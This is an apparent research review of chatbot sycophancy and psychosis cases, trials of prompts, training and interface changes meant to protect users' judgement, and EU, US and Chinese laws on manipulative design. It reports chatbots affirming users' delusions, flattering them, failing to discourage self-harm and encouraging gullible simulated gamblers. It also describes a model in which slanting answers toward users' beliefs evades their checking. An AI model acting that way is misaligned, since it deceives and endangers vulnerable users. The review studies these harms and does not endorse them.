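Some people who use chatbots would have become psychotic without them. Suppose two adults in 10,000 have a first episode of psychosis each year. If a chatbot had a billion adult users, 200,000 of them would have a first episode each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Many would have talked to it about their delusions, and some of those conversations would look terrible afterwards. So a few hundred cases, however distressing, can't show that chatbots have raised the rate of psychosis.

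They can't show that chatbots are safe either. If the chatbot in this example raised the risk by a tenth, it would cause 20,000 extra cases a year. No support group or newspaper could tell those cases apart from the other 200,000.

### Whether the chatbot caused the illness

A single case can suggest a cause but rarely proves it. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness, who began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis. Over eight weeks he became manic. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT repeatedly reinforced these beliefs. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full time.

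Østergaard concludes that the case supports the view that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. Doctors found no drug use or physical illness to explain the episode, which does support that view. However, mania can begin in someone's twenties without an obvious cause, and it often makes people talk more, sleep less and throw themselves into projects. The heavy use of ChatGPT may therefore have been partly a symptom. It's also possible that early mania led him to use the chatbot more, and that its agreement then made the mania worse.

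Someone who has never been psychotic may still have a hidden vulnerability to psychosis. The Pulitzer Center published the story of Jim, who had never been psychotic or manic before he talked to the chatbot Grok, but who had been diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder and had once been addicted to heroin. The head of psychiatry at the University of Michigan's medical centre says in Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* that psychosis often follows a trigger, such as a strong drug or a bereavement, in someone with an underlying vulnerability. A chatbot could be such a trigger, and it would then be a cause of some episodes even though most people could have the same conversation without becoming ill.

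### Evidence from hospital records

Hospital records are a better starting point than volunteers because they include patients who never contacted a journalist or a lawyer. According to PsyPost, a Danish team searched more than ten million clinical notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings. Moore and colleagues report that the team found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role, or about one in 1,400.

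That figure is probably too low as a share of patients, because staff could record chatbot use only if they knew about it. Østergaard, who worked on the study, called the cases "the tip of the iceberg" in an interview with Neuroscience News. He also accepted that greater awareness among staff probably explains part of the rise in such notes. Everyone in the study was already receiving psychiatric care, so the figure doesn't measure the risk to other users.

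A newer American study of psychosis searched a large medical centre's records up to April 2026 and linked chatbots to worsening symptoms in a small fraction of patients. Of these cases, 61% involved a first episode (Dolan, 2026, *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*). First-episode patients may be especially vulnerable, perhaps because they haven't yet learned to recognise their delusions. But they also tend to be young, and young people are more likely to use chatbots for mental health advice. The 61% would be more informative if compared with the share of first episodes among patients of the same age who used chatbots without getting worse.

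Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Dated messages could show whether a patient's delusions began before the chatbot started agreeing with them. To estimate how much the agreement contributed to the delusions, the researchers would also need logs from similar patients who talked to chatbots just as much and stayed well.

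## Trials of design changes that protect judgement

In these trials, researchers change the chatbot, the interface or what the user knows beforehand, then compare the results. This can show whether a different chatbot would have done less harm, which records of delusional conversations can't. Telling chatbots to agree less has produced the largest improvements so far, but mostly in tests with simulated users.

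### Instructions to agree less

A developer can give a model instructions, called a system prompt, that apply throughout a conversation. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested different system prompts on eight recent models, including some from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A simulated user sent each model five messages and pressed it to agree. In one conversation, a user worried about a performance review wanted help to justify manipulating test data. Another model then judged whether the replies were sycophantic and whether they dealt properly with the user's feelings and choices.

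The researchers scored these separately because a chatbot can fail at either. Suppose a man says his friends humiliated him for believing the earth is flat. A chatbot would be sycophantic if it agreed that the earth is flat, and cold if it lectured him on physics and ignored the humiliation.

With an ordinary prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the 390 conversations designed to test for it. A prompt that put accuracy first cut these rates by 24 to 57 percentage points, but all eight models' replies became colder. The researchers then wrote a prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth, and tried it on four models. The table shows the results for two of them.

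| Prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold | GPT-6-Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6-Astra: cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

The combined prompt cut sycophancy by roughly half or more in all four models without making any of them colder. But the researchers had tuned it by hand to the judge's scoring rules, so it may do less well elsewhere. The rates for the ordinary prompt are also probably higher than in everyday use, because the scenarios put users' claims under sustained pressure and the researchers favoured versions that one of the eight models had already failed. Reassuringly, the judge found no case of a model keeping its position after the user had supplied good evidence against it.

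Naveed and Fain tested a similar instruction that gave a chatbot an "objective" persona. This version was more accurate under pressure than the default chatbot, but real users trusted it less, giving it an average score of 3.73 out of 5 compared with 4.26. The instruction had almost no effect on general knowledge, as both versions got 53% to 54% of a standard set of questions right.

The objective persona was also less effective in quarrels than its accuracy under pressure might suggest. When Naveed and Fain described the same conflict from each side, the default told both parties they were in the right in 25% of cases, and the objective persona still did so in 19%. Pulipaka and colleagues didn't ask real people to rate their warm but accurate version, so it's unclear whether warmth would restore the lost approval.

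Another approach is to hide the user's opinion from the model. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) let models consult a copy of themselves that couldn't see biasing details. In the tests of bias, both models tested mostly adopted the copy's decision. To test for sycophancy, the researchers wrote 60 disputes, such as whether roommates should wash their dishes straight after dinner or leave them to soak. Hiding which opinion is the user's makes sense when the model has both sides of an argument, but it can't help much when the model has only the user's account.

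### Changes to training

A fix in training would reach everyone who uses a model, including people who use it through software with its own system prompt. Pulipaka and colleagues write that no such fix is yet established, and cite work in which even carefully filtered training data produced sycophancy. The penalty for agreement that Shapira and colleagues proposed has not been tested in training either.

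*A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) retrained only the parts of a model that seemed responsible for sycophancy. This method did better on several tests with a 9-billion-parameter model and worse with a 2-billion-parameter one. Both models are small and old, so the results are weak evidence about current chatbots.

Warmth and accuracy may also be harder to combine through training than through prompting. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in *Nature* in 2026 that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

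### Conversations with deluded users

Chatbots differ in how they respond to delusions. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London had a simulated user with signs of psychosis talk to several chatbots. Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model gave calming replies, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*. Developers can evidently do better than the worst of these chatbots, but the comparison doesn't show which part of a model's design made the difference.

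*Lost in Delusion* (2026) compared eight ways of preparing a model's reply. When the user was distressed but not deluded, having the model assess the user's distress before replying cut the odds of a reply that enabled harm by about 64%. This benefit almost disappeared when the user was also deluded. Having the model assess the user's delusional beliefs and giving it explicit guidance worked better. Across the conversations, this combination roughly halved the odds of enabling harm and nearly doubled the odds that the model would intervene, for example by suggesting help. Guidance without an assessment had no detectable effect on intervention, so a model may need a prompt to look for the problem before it uses the guidance.

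The effect of a single correction seems to wear off. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) simulated users discussing delusional ideas with a few models, mainly Claude Haiku 5.5. Telling a model to be honest partway through the conversation made it push back, but within a few turns it was affirming the ideas again. The same model criticised the same claims correctly when given them outside the conversation, so lack of knowledge wasn't the cause.

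Luthra suspects that the model's earlier agreement outweighs one correction, though these small tests don't establish this. The suspicion fits what Mehta and colleagues found in real users' chat logs, where chatbots' own earlier messages were the strongest influence on delusional content over time. A system prompt should work better than a single correction because it stays in place. Still, the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues had only five replies each, far fewer than the people in the logs received.

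Asking a model to reconsider its answer could make it more likely to endorse a user's false claim. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) examined medical conversations in which the model had the correct answer in its instructions. In longer conversations, the model endorsed the user's false claim less than 2% of the time when it spent little of its written reasoning reviewing its own answer, and about 77% of the time when it spent more than 40% on this. Pressure from the user may have caused both the self-review and the false endorsements, so the figures don't prove that reflection does harm, but they make it risky to assume that it helps.

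### Feedback and friction in the interface

*Designing Against Deskilling* tested a change that left all of the chatbot's help available. In August 2026, 704 adults in Britain practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test alone. During practice, most had a chatbot that gave hints by default and full answers on request. After each problem, some saw a short note about how they had used the chatbot, what that meant for their practice and what to watch for next. The researchers call this metacognitive feedback because it is meant to help people monitor their own thinking. Others earned more points for correct answers if they had asked for less help.

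| Practice conditions | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | 65% |
| Chatbot | 18% | 62% |
| Chatbot and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Chatbot and points for effort | 15% | 58% |
| Chatbot, feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a full answer and raised the odds of getting a test question right by about half. Both results were statistically significant only in one-sided tests, which are easier to pass, so they need repeating. People who got feedback did about as well as those who had practised without a chatbot, so at best the feedback prevented a loss too small for the trial to detect.

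The notes didn't detectably improve calibration, measured by how accurately people predicted their test scores and how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This was a weak test of whether people can learn calibration, because the notes described how they had used the chatbot, not how accurate their confidence had been. Six questions also give only a rough measure of one person's calibration. Direct calibration practice would tell people how often they had been right when they said they were 80% sure. The closest evidence on such practice so far is Li and colleagues' finding that immediate feedback weakened an AI system's influence on people's self-confidence.

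The feedback seems to have placed little burden on users, who reported less mental effort than people in the points scheme. Those in the points scheme consulted the chatbot less often but didn't score higher. Having to ask for a full answer may also have protected people, since fewer than 40% of those with the plain chatbot ever asked for one. Stricter tutors never give answers. That can preserve later test scores, but it can also discourage weaker students, and others switch to a different chatbot.

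Some interfaces make people reason about a question before they see the AI's answer, for example by giving their own answer first. Research cited in *Designing Against Deskilling* suggests that such steps can make people more critical of AI advice, but that it is easier to get people to rely on AI less than to get them to rely on it at the right times. The person's first answer should stay hidden from a sycophantic chatbot. Otherwise the chatbot will agree with it, as happened with participants' guesses in the number-rule experiment.

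Showing the AI's uncertainty could help people decide what to check, provided that the uncertainty is well calibrated. Otherwise, users might adopt the AI's unwarranted doubt as easily as its unwarranted certainty.

Pauses cut the Danish teenagers' screen time with little downside for them, but neither that trial nor the British trial with time limits tested whether people judged what they read any better.

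### Warnings and lessons

A warning can protect people from a chatbot that argues against them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a chatbot that was trying to change their views. Some first read a very short warning that developers or users can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present only one side of an issue.

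Participants who were warned changed their views 48% less than the others did (95% interval 37% to 60%), a difference of about two points on a scale from 0 to 100. Telling people which way the chatbot would argue had no detectable extra benefit. The warning didn't significantly reduce their trust in AI generally.

The warning may have removed more than half of the actual persuasion. The chatbot nearly always argued against people's first answers, and people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the second time by chance. Some of the change in unwarned participants' answers was therefore probably not persuasion.

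Warnings about flattery have done less well. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked about a real conflict to a chatbot that had been told to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw no label, and the rest saw one of three banners throughout the chat. A banner saying only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. The other two warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and one added that this could harm users' relationships and well-being.

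Both banners made people trust the chatbot less and think it less objective. Neither significantly reduced people's belief that they were in the right or made them more willing to repair the relationship.

The title goes further than the data, however. The two banners lowered trust and perceived objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and belief in being right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09. The effects on belief in being right could be due to chance, but they aren't much smaller than the others. Ibrahim and colleagues had also decided in advance to treat an effect as negligible only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15, and they couldn't rule that out for either banner's effect on belief in being right.

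The trial also had no group that used a neutral chatbot, so it doesn't show how much the flattery influenced people without a warning banner. If the flattering chat raised people's belief in being right by 0.2 standard deviations, a warning that halved the effect would lower that belief by only 0.1. The researchers estimated a reduction of about that size, but the trial was too small to detect it reliably. Flattery warnings may therefore work about as well as political ones, or they may have no effect.

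Warnings about flattery may work less well than warnings about political persuasion, because they have to make people doubt an opinion they already hold rather than help them keep it. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that their banners left people feeling just as understood and cared for, and that people often think a bias affects everyone but themselves. They also cite a study by Marvel and Ju in which labels failed to stop sycophantic chatbots from making people overconfident in political discussions. Teaching people about AI may not be enough either. Puppart and Aru found in 2025 that a short AI literacy course didn't reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations.

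### Better judgement or more suspicion

Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether warned people could still learn from an accurate chatbot. If a warning halves the effect of all a chatbot's claims, it protects people from the false ones but also makes them discount good evidence, such as accurate arguments against conspiracy theories. A better trial would give warned and unwarned people both honest and misleading chatbots, and see whether the warning mainly reduced the influence of the misleading ones.

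If users are more likely to check surprising answers, companies could also have a reason to make chatbots more sycophantic. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, the economists Cheng and Reshidi (2026) model a company that wants its chatbot to look as reliable as advertised to users who don't know how reliable it is on their topic. If users check surprising answers much more often than unsurprising ones, the company's best policy is to slant at least some answers towards what users already believe, roughly because expected answers are less likely to be checked. If users check all answers equally often, the best policy is to exaggerate in the other direction, and telling the truth is not the best policy under any pattern of checking.

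This result is about incentives, not about any real company. But it's a reason to be careful with the natural advice to check whatever sounds surprising, because a user who follows it will rarely check the answers that flatter her.

It is also unknown whether the gains last. The trials of political warnings, flattery banners and metacognitive feedback each measured results within a single session. A banner may lose its effect once someone has seen it many times. The simulated users who knew about sycophancy were much safer than the others, but they never forgot the warning, as real people might.

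### Developers' own rules

The largest developers have published rules on flattery or manipulation. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic wrote that Claude should not flatter or manipulate people. OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy in February 2025. Two months later, OpenAI released the sycophantic update to ChatGPT without running any test that would have caught the problem. A written rule evidently offers little protection unless someone checks whether the model follows it.

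Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers a different danger, that someone could misuse a model's ability to manipulate people and cause severe harm. The company's experiments on manipulation help to measure that ability. A model could pass such a test and still tell users that their bad ideas are good ones. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate of sycophancy of the eight models that Pulipaka and colleagues tested, and no model from any of the three companies had a rate below 26%. These rates show that the rules haven't solved the problem, but not how often the companies' models break them in ordinary use, because the test scenarios were deliberately difficult.

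### Whether protection is paternalistic

Many people like agreeable chatbots, so a company that makes its chatbot less agreeable may be overruling its users for their own good. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without knowing which was which. Of the three, 54.6% said they would most like to keep talking to the sycophantic one. People who chose it were more likely than those who chose another chatbot to say that their choice understood them best and was the easiest to talk to.

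Defenders of protective design can reply that defaults already steer people. An app has to either start the next video or wait, and every chatbot has some tendency to agree or disagree. Companies have already made these choices, often to increase engagement, so leaving a product unchanged doesn't free its users from influence. But this doesn't show that a researcher's default would be better than a company's.

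What people choose for themselves can help settle whether a design change is paternalistic, and their choices differ by feature. Most of the phone users studied by Allcott and colleagues took up optional time limits, whereas many of the Netflix viewers who had tried going without autoplay planned to turn it back on. A limit that people set for themselves is hardly paternalistic, and a default that they can easily change is only mildly so. The objection of paternalism is much stronger against restrictions that adults can't remove.

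The objection that users should get the chatbot they choose is weaker when applied to accuracy. A chatbot can comfort someone after a quarrel without declaring that the other person was at fault. The 500 people chose between whole personalities after short chats, and nobody told them that one chatbot would take their side whatever they had done. Their choice therefore doesn't show that they wanted false reassurance. A company could let adults choose a gentler or blunter manner and hold both to the same standard of accuracy.

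That compromise doesn't help when a user sincerely wants a chatbot to confirm a delusion. The chatbot then has to refuse something he wants, and it would be misleading to say he really prefers the refusal. The better justification for refusing is the danger to him or to other people, which is greater if he plans to stop taking his medication than if he thinks the earth is flat.

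## Laws against manipulative design

A company can drop a voluntary safeguard whenever it drives away too many users. Laws can make safeguards compulsory, but lawmakers first have to define manipulation clearly enough for a court to recognise it. The European Union has tried to ban manipulative techniques directly, while American states have mostly required disclosures or sued over harm.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

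Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from a German regulator, explains that the ban applies only when a system meets several conditions together:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
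3. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to *Chapter II*, part of an unofficial guide to the Act.

The EU AI Act's ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* extend the ban to systems that learn manipulative tactics in training, for instance because human raters reward them. The guidelines aren't binding, as DLA Piper (2025) pointed out when they were still a draft, so courts could read "purposefully" more strictly and exclude accidental manipulation.

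Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is thinking of giving up his psychiatric medication. The chatbot praises his courage, and he stops taking the drug and becomes seriously ill. The harm is plainly significant, and the praise could count as a manipulative technique if the chatbot learned to flatter from users' thumbs-up ratings. But a regulator would also have to show that the praise impaired his judgement and that he would otherwise have kept taking the drug, which is difficult.

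Most flattery would fall outside the ban, because Article 5 covers epistemic manipulation only when it changes what people do. A student who is flattered into overrating her essay has a false belief but hasn't made a harmful decision. A company could also cite in its defense the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, in which an ordinary chatbot's slanted advice reduced people's errors on average.

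It is easier to show that an engagement feed changed behaviour than that it caused significant harm. Phone users who set their own limits cut their use by 22 minutes a day, which suggests that they hadn't wanted to spend that time, but few courts would call the loss significant. A feed that repeatedly shows self-harm videos to a depressed teenager is a stronger case. The guidelines require a plausible or reasonably likely causal link between the technique and the distorted behaviour, according to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). That helps a regulator, who can't test the link by experimenting on the teenager. The ban doesn't cover some features at all. For example, a timer that starts the next episode after five seconds follows a fixed rule, so on its own it isn't an AI system.

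A neighbouring clause bans AI systems that harmfully exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It doesn't mention gullibility, so it might not cover a chatbot like the one that learned to encourage simulated gamblers who were profiled as gullible.

### Feeds under the Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms, which publish what their users post, from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. It does not apply to practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) calls this gap deliberate.

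Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations, and Article 38 requires the largest ones to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. A user can therefore learn that viewing time affects recommendations, but not why a particular video appeared. The alternative feed may also come too late to help long-standing users. On X, switching off the algorithmic ranking didn't change users' political opinions, perhaps because they still followed the accounts it had led them to.

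The largest platforms must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to children and mental health. The Commission can enforce this duty without proving that any particular user was harmed, and it has used the DSA against TikTok's design. In February 2026 it provisionally found that endless scrolling could push people into "autopilot mode", Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

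In November the Commission accused TikTok of leading people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos through its "For You" feed, for example about weight loss or mental health struggles. It wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time, give more weight to explicit preferences and make user controls easier to reach (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The two-self model supports ending the reliance on viewing time. TikTok already had a "not interested" button, but the Commission judged it ineffective. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate".

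Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that officials said they knew of no regulator anywhere that had taken such action before. One official described it as "addressing a business model". Neither finding is final. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, or about $11 billion based on the $186 billion in revenue that ByteDance reportedly hoped for in 2025.

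The scrolling trials described earlier can't show how much the Commission's changes would help, but the Commission can win its case without that evidence. It says TikTok's own risk assessments identified some of these problems, and that the company then failed to analyse them properly.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, so it isn't yet law. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), this proposal and the KIDS Act, another recent proposal, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

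Article 10 of the proposed EU Digital Fairness Act would forbid any trader to run an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. This would be much easier to enforce than the AI Act's ban, because it doesn't require significant harm. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". Consumer law protects such decisions, so an app that manipulated someone into watching ten more videos could break the law even if she paid nothing. It is less clear whether a chatbot's flattering replies would count as part of its interface.

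The proposal's test for vulnerable consumers includes credulity and any misfortune serious enough to impair judgement. It could therefore protect gullible or recently bereaved people, whom the AI Act's list doesn't mention.

The proposal would ban some tricks outright, such as false claims of low stock and nagging pop-ups. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that adults would also get the right to switch off features that companies designed to encourage compulsive use, or should have known would encourage it. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), written by an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that the proposal still leaves too much responsibility with users. The Netflix experiment gives this objection some support, since some viewers who had to turn autoplay off for the study planned to leave it off afterwards.

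The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, or about €30 per person in the EU. That figure includes the value of lost time, so it depends on how much of that time people would rather have spent on something else.

A list of banned tricks may also become outdated. Albert, Sax and Helberger argue in *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that manipulative patterns predictably follow from business models that depend on engagement. If so, companies will look for new tricks as the law bans old ones. The proposal would let the Commission add to the list without new legislation, which should help, but the Commission would still be reacting to new tricks.

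### American laws on chatbots and feeds

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for conversations about suicide. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a similar crisis procedure and, for users of all ages, a notice every three hours that the companion isn't human.

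The crisis procedures address a failure seen in the logs of delusional spirals, where chatbots often did nothing to discourage self-harm. The notices look less useful, because a similar banner had no detectable effect in the trial of warning labels. Neither law prohibits chatbots that agree with everything a user believes.

California came close to a rule on sycophancy. A bill, AB 1064, would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably prioritize validating their beliefs over accuracy or their safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, saying it could lead to a total ban on children using such products.

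California's SB 976 and New York's SAFE for Kids Act, both from 2024, restrict "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. They define an addictive feed roughly as one that chooses or ranks posts using information about the user, so the states don't have to prove that a feed is addictive. But this definition also covers harmless personalised feeds, and it doesn't cover an endless feed that shows everyone the same posts.

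The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices, and against unfair ones that cause substantial injury consumers can't reasonably avoid, if no benefit outweighs that injury. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had tricked people into subscribing to Prime and made cancelling difficult. Injury from an unwanted subscription is much easier to show than injury from an unwanted hour of video, because the subscription costs a definite sum. The same month, without accusing them of wrongdoing, the agency ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test and limit the harm that companion chatbots may do to children.

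### The trials over addictive social media

Section 230, part of a 1996 American law, protects platforms from most claims about what their users post. Plaintiffs have tried to avoid this obstacle by suing over design instead. In March 2026, in the first such case to reach a verdict, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed Instagram and YouTube in ways that fostered addictive use. The jury found that this negligence had contributed substantially to the mental health problems of the plaintiff, Kaley G.M., and awarded her $6 million. *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that half of the award was punishment for acting with malice.

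The jurors split ten to two on every question about negligence and failure to warn, according to Good Morning America (2026). A civil verdict in California needs nine votes. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta and Google appealed in July.

Companies have since settled most of the test cases. In the second Los Angeles trial, two teenagers blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for compulsive habits that began in childhood. They had already settled with TikTok and YouTube, and Meta settled with both teenagers just before or during jury selection, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap then settled, which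 ended the trial. The first school district chosen for a federal trial also settled. Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, said in May that the next district's case would go to trial in January 2027.

The largest result is Meta's August 2026 agreement with nearly every state. Meta would pay up to $17.1 billion, at least $12.1 billion of it over ten years, according to MLex (2026). It would also change Instagram and Facebook to reduce how much young people use them. The deal still needed court approval when the California Attorney General announced it in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

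The guaranteed payments average about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue, which Newsday (2026) reports as $201 billion. Florida's attorney general, whose state is outside the deal, called the settlement "peanuts", according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*. The design changes could matter more than the money. But a settlement doesn't establish which features did harm, and someone would have to measure the effects of removing them to find out whether it helped.

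The pending lawsuits over chatbot delusions raise similar questions about negligence. Section 230 may protect chatbot companies less, because the chatbot generated the words at issue.

### China's rules on emotional dependence

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, forbid models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. They also require platforms to let people turn off personalised recommendations.

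In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures for human-like AI services. The draft would bar providers from designing these services to replace human company, control users' psychology or induce dependence. Providers would have to show a reminder after two hours of continuous use and have a human take over if a user spoke explicitly of suicide. Companion services would also have to let users leave easily, a rule aimed at apps that answer goodbyes with pleas to stay.

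The draft went further than the American laws by calling for providers to assess users' emotions and level of dependence. A company that does this collects very intimate data, which the Chinese state may be able to obtain. The company could also misuse the assessment to target dependent users.

### What each approach reaches

| Approach | Example | What enforcers must show | Routes it mainly reaches |
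|---|---|---|---|
| Banning techniques | AI Act, Article 5 | A manipulative technique, an impaired decision and significant harm | Flattery and overwhelming stimuli, in extreme cases |
| Requiring disclosure | New York's companion law | A missing notice or crisis procedure | Flattery, weakly |
| Duty of care | DSA rules on systemic risk | That a platform failed to assess or reduce a risk | Overwhelming stimuli in feeds |
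| Suing for harm | Los Angeles trials | Negligence that contributed to one person's injury | Overwhelming stimuli, and flattery if the chatbot suits succeed |

These laws can punish a company for exaggerating a chatbot's accuracy, but they can do little about users who overrate their own judgement. Flooding users with information is also hard to regulate. The chatbot that gave a voter forty figures about a tax proposal would probably break none of these laws if most of the figures were accurate.

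Bots that pose as people are simpler to regulate. Since 2019, California has banned undisclosed bots that try to mislead people into buying something or voting a certain way, though enforcers still have to find the operator.

### How manipulation could be proved

A lawsuit has to link one person's injury to one product, which is difficult when the product slightly raises a risk that already exists. In the earlier example, a chatbot caused 20,000 cases of psychosis a year on top of 200,000 that would have happened anyway, so the chance that it caused any particular case is about 9%. Without other evidence, every patient's claim would fail a "more likely than not" test, even though the chatbot made 20,000 people ill. A claim could pass on statistics alone only if the chatbot more than doubled the risk.

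The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether design contributed substantially to the plaintiff's problems, a standard that allows for other causes. But jurors still had to judge how one woman would have fared without Instagram and YouTube. A duty of care suits small, widespread risks better because a regulator can consider all users together.

Companies hold the best evidence of how features affect their users as a whole, because they routinely test features on random groups of them. Such a test can show that autoplay lengthens sessions. To show manipulation, a regulator would also need evidence that people didn't want the extra time, perhaps from surveys or from the time limits people set when given the option. For a chatbot, the regulator could compare the advice given to users who stated opposite opinions about the same facts.

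Internal documents can show what a company knew. The attorney general of Washington, D.C., says Meta's research confirmed that its platforms were addictive, according to News From The States. In November 2025, plaintiffs in the federal cases described a 2020 Meta study in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. They alleged that Meta hid the result, while Meta said it stopped the study because the method was flawed. The participants knew they had quit and may have expected to feel better, so the study is weak evidence about Facebook's effects. It better supports the claim that Meta had a reason to investigate those effects, which is relevant to whether the company was negligent.

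### The case against regulation

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, argues that laws on feeds restrict speech. It says that choosing and ordering posts is an editorial judgement, like laying out a newspaper's front page, and that the state should not limit it just because readers find the result too absorbing. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that a platform engages in expression when it applies its own content standards to a feed. The Court left open whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. In September 2025, a federal appeals court declined to block most of SB 976 but blocked a rule on showing minors how many likes a post has.

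This objection is strongest when a law depends on the content of posts. Ordering a platform to stop recommending sad videos would come much closer to censorship than ordering it to stop counting viewing time.

Critics also say that the rules are too vague to follow. According to a comment in Briefly's *What do Europeans have to say about the Digital Fairness Act?*, "addictive design" could cover everything from endless scrolling to elements "that make digital products what they are". The two-self model shows why this is a real problem, since sessions can also grow longer because the content has improved. Companies would have 12 months after the Digital Fairness Act enters into force to redesign their interfaces, which EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers short.

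Others doubt that the harm is large or clear enough to justify the rules. After the Los Angeles verdict, Meta said that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Scientific American mentions evidence that young people who use social media in moderation report higher well-being than those who don't use it. This is only a correlation, but if moderate use does help, strict limits could deprive many teenagers of a benefit to protect a smaller number.

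When such laws cover adults, opponents can also object that they are paternalistic. This objection is stronger against a ban on autoplay than against a right to switch it off.
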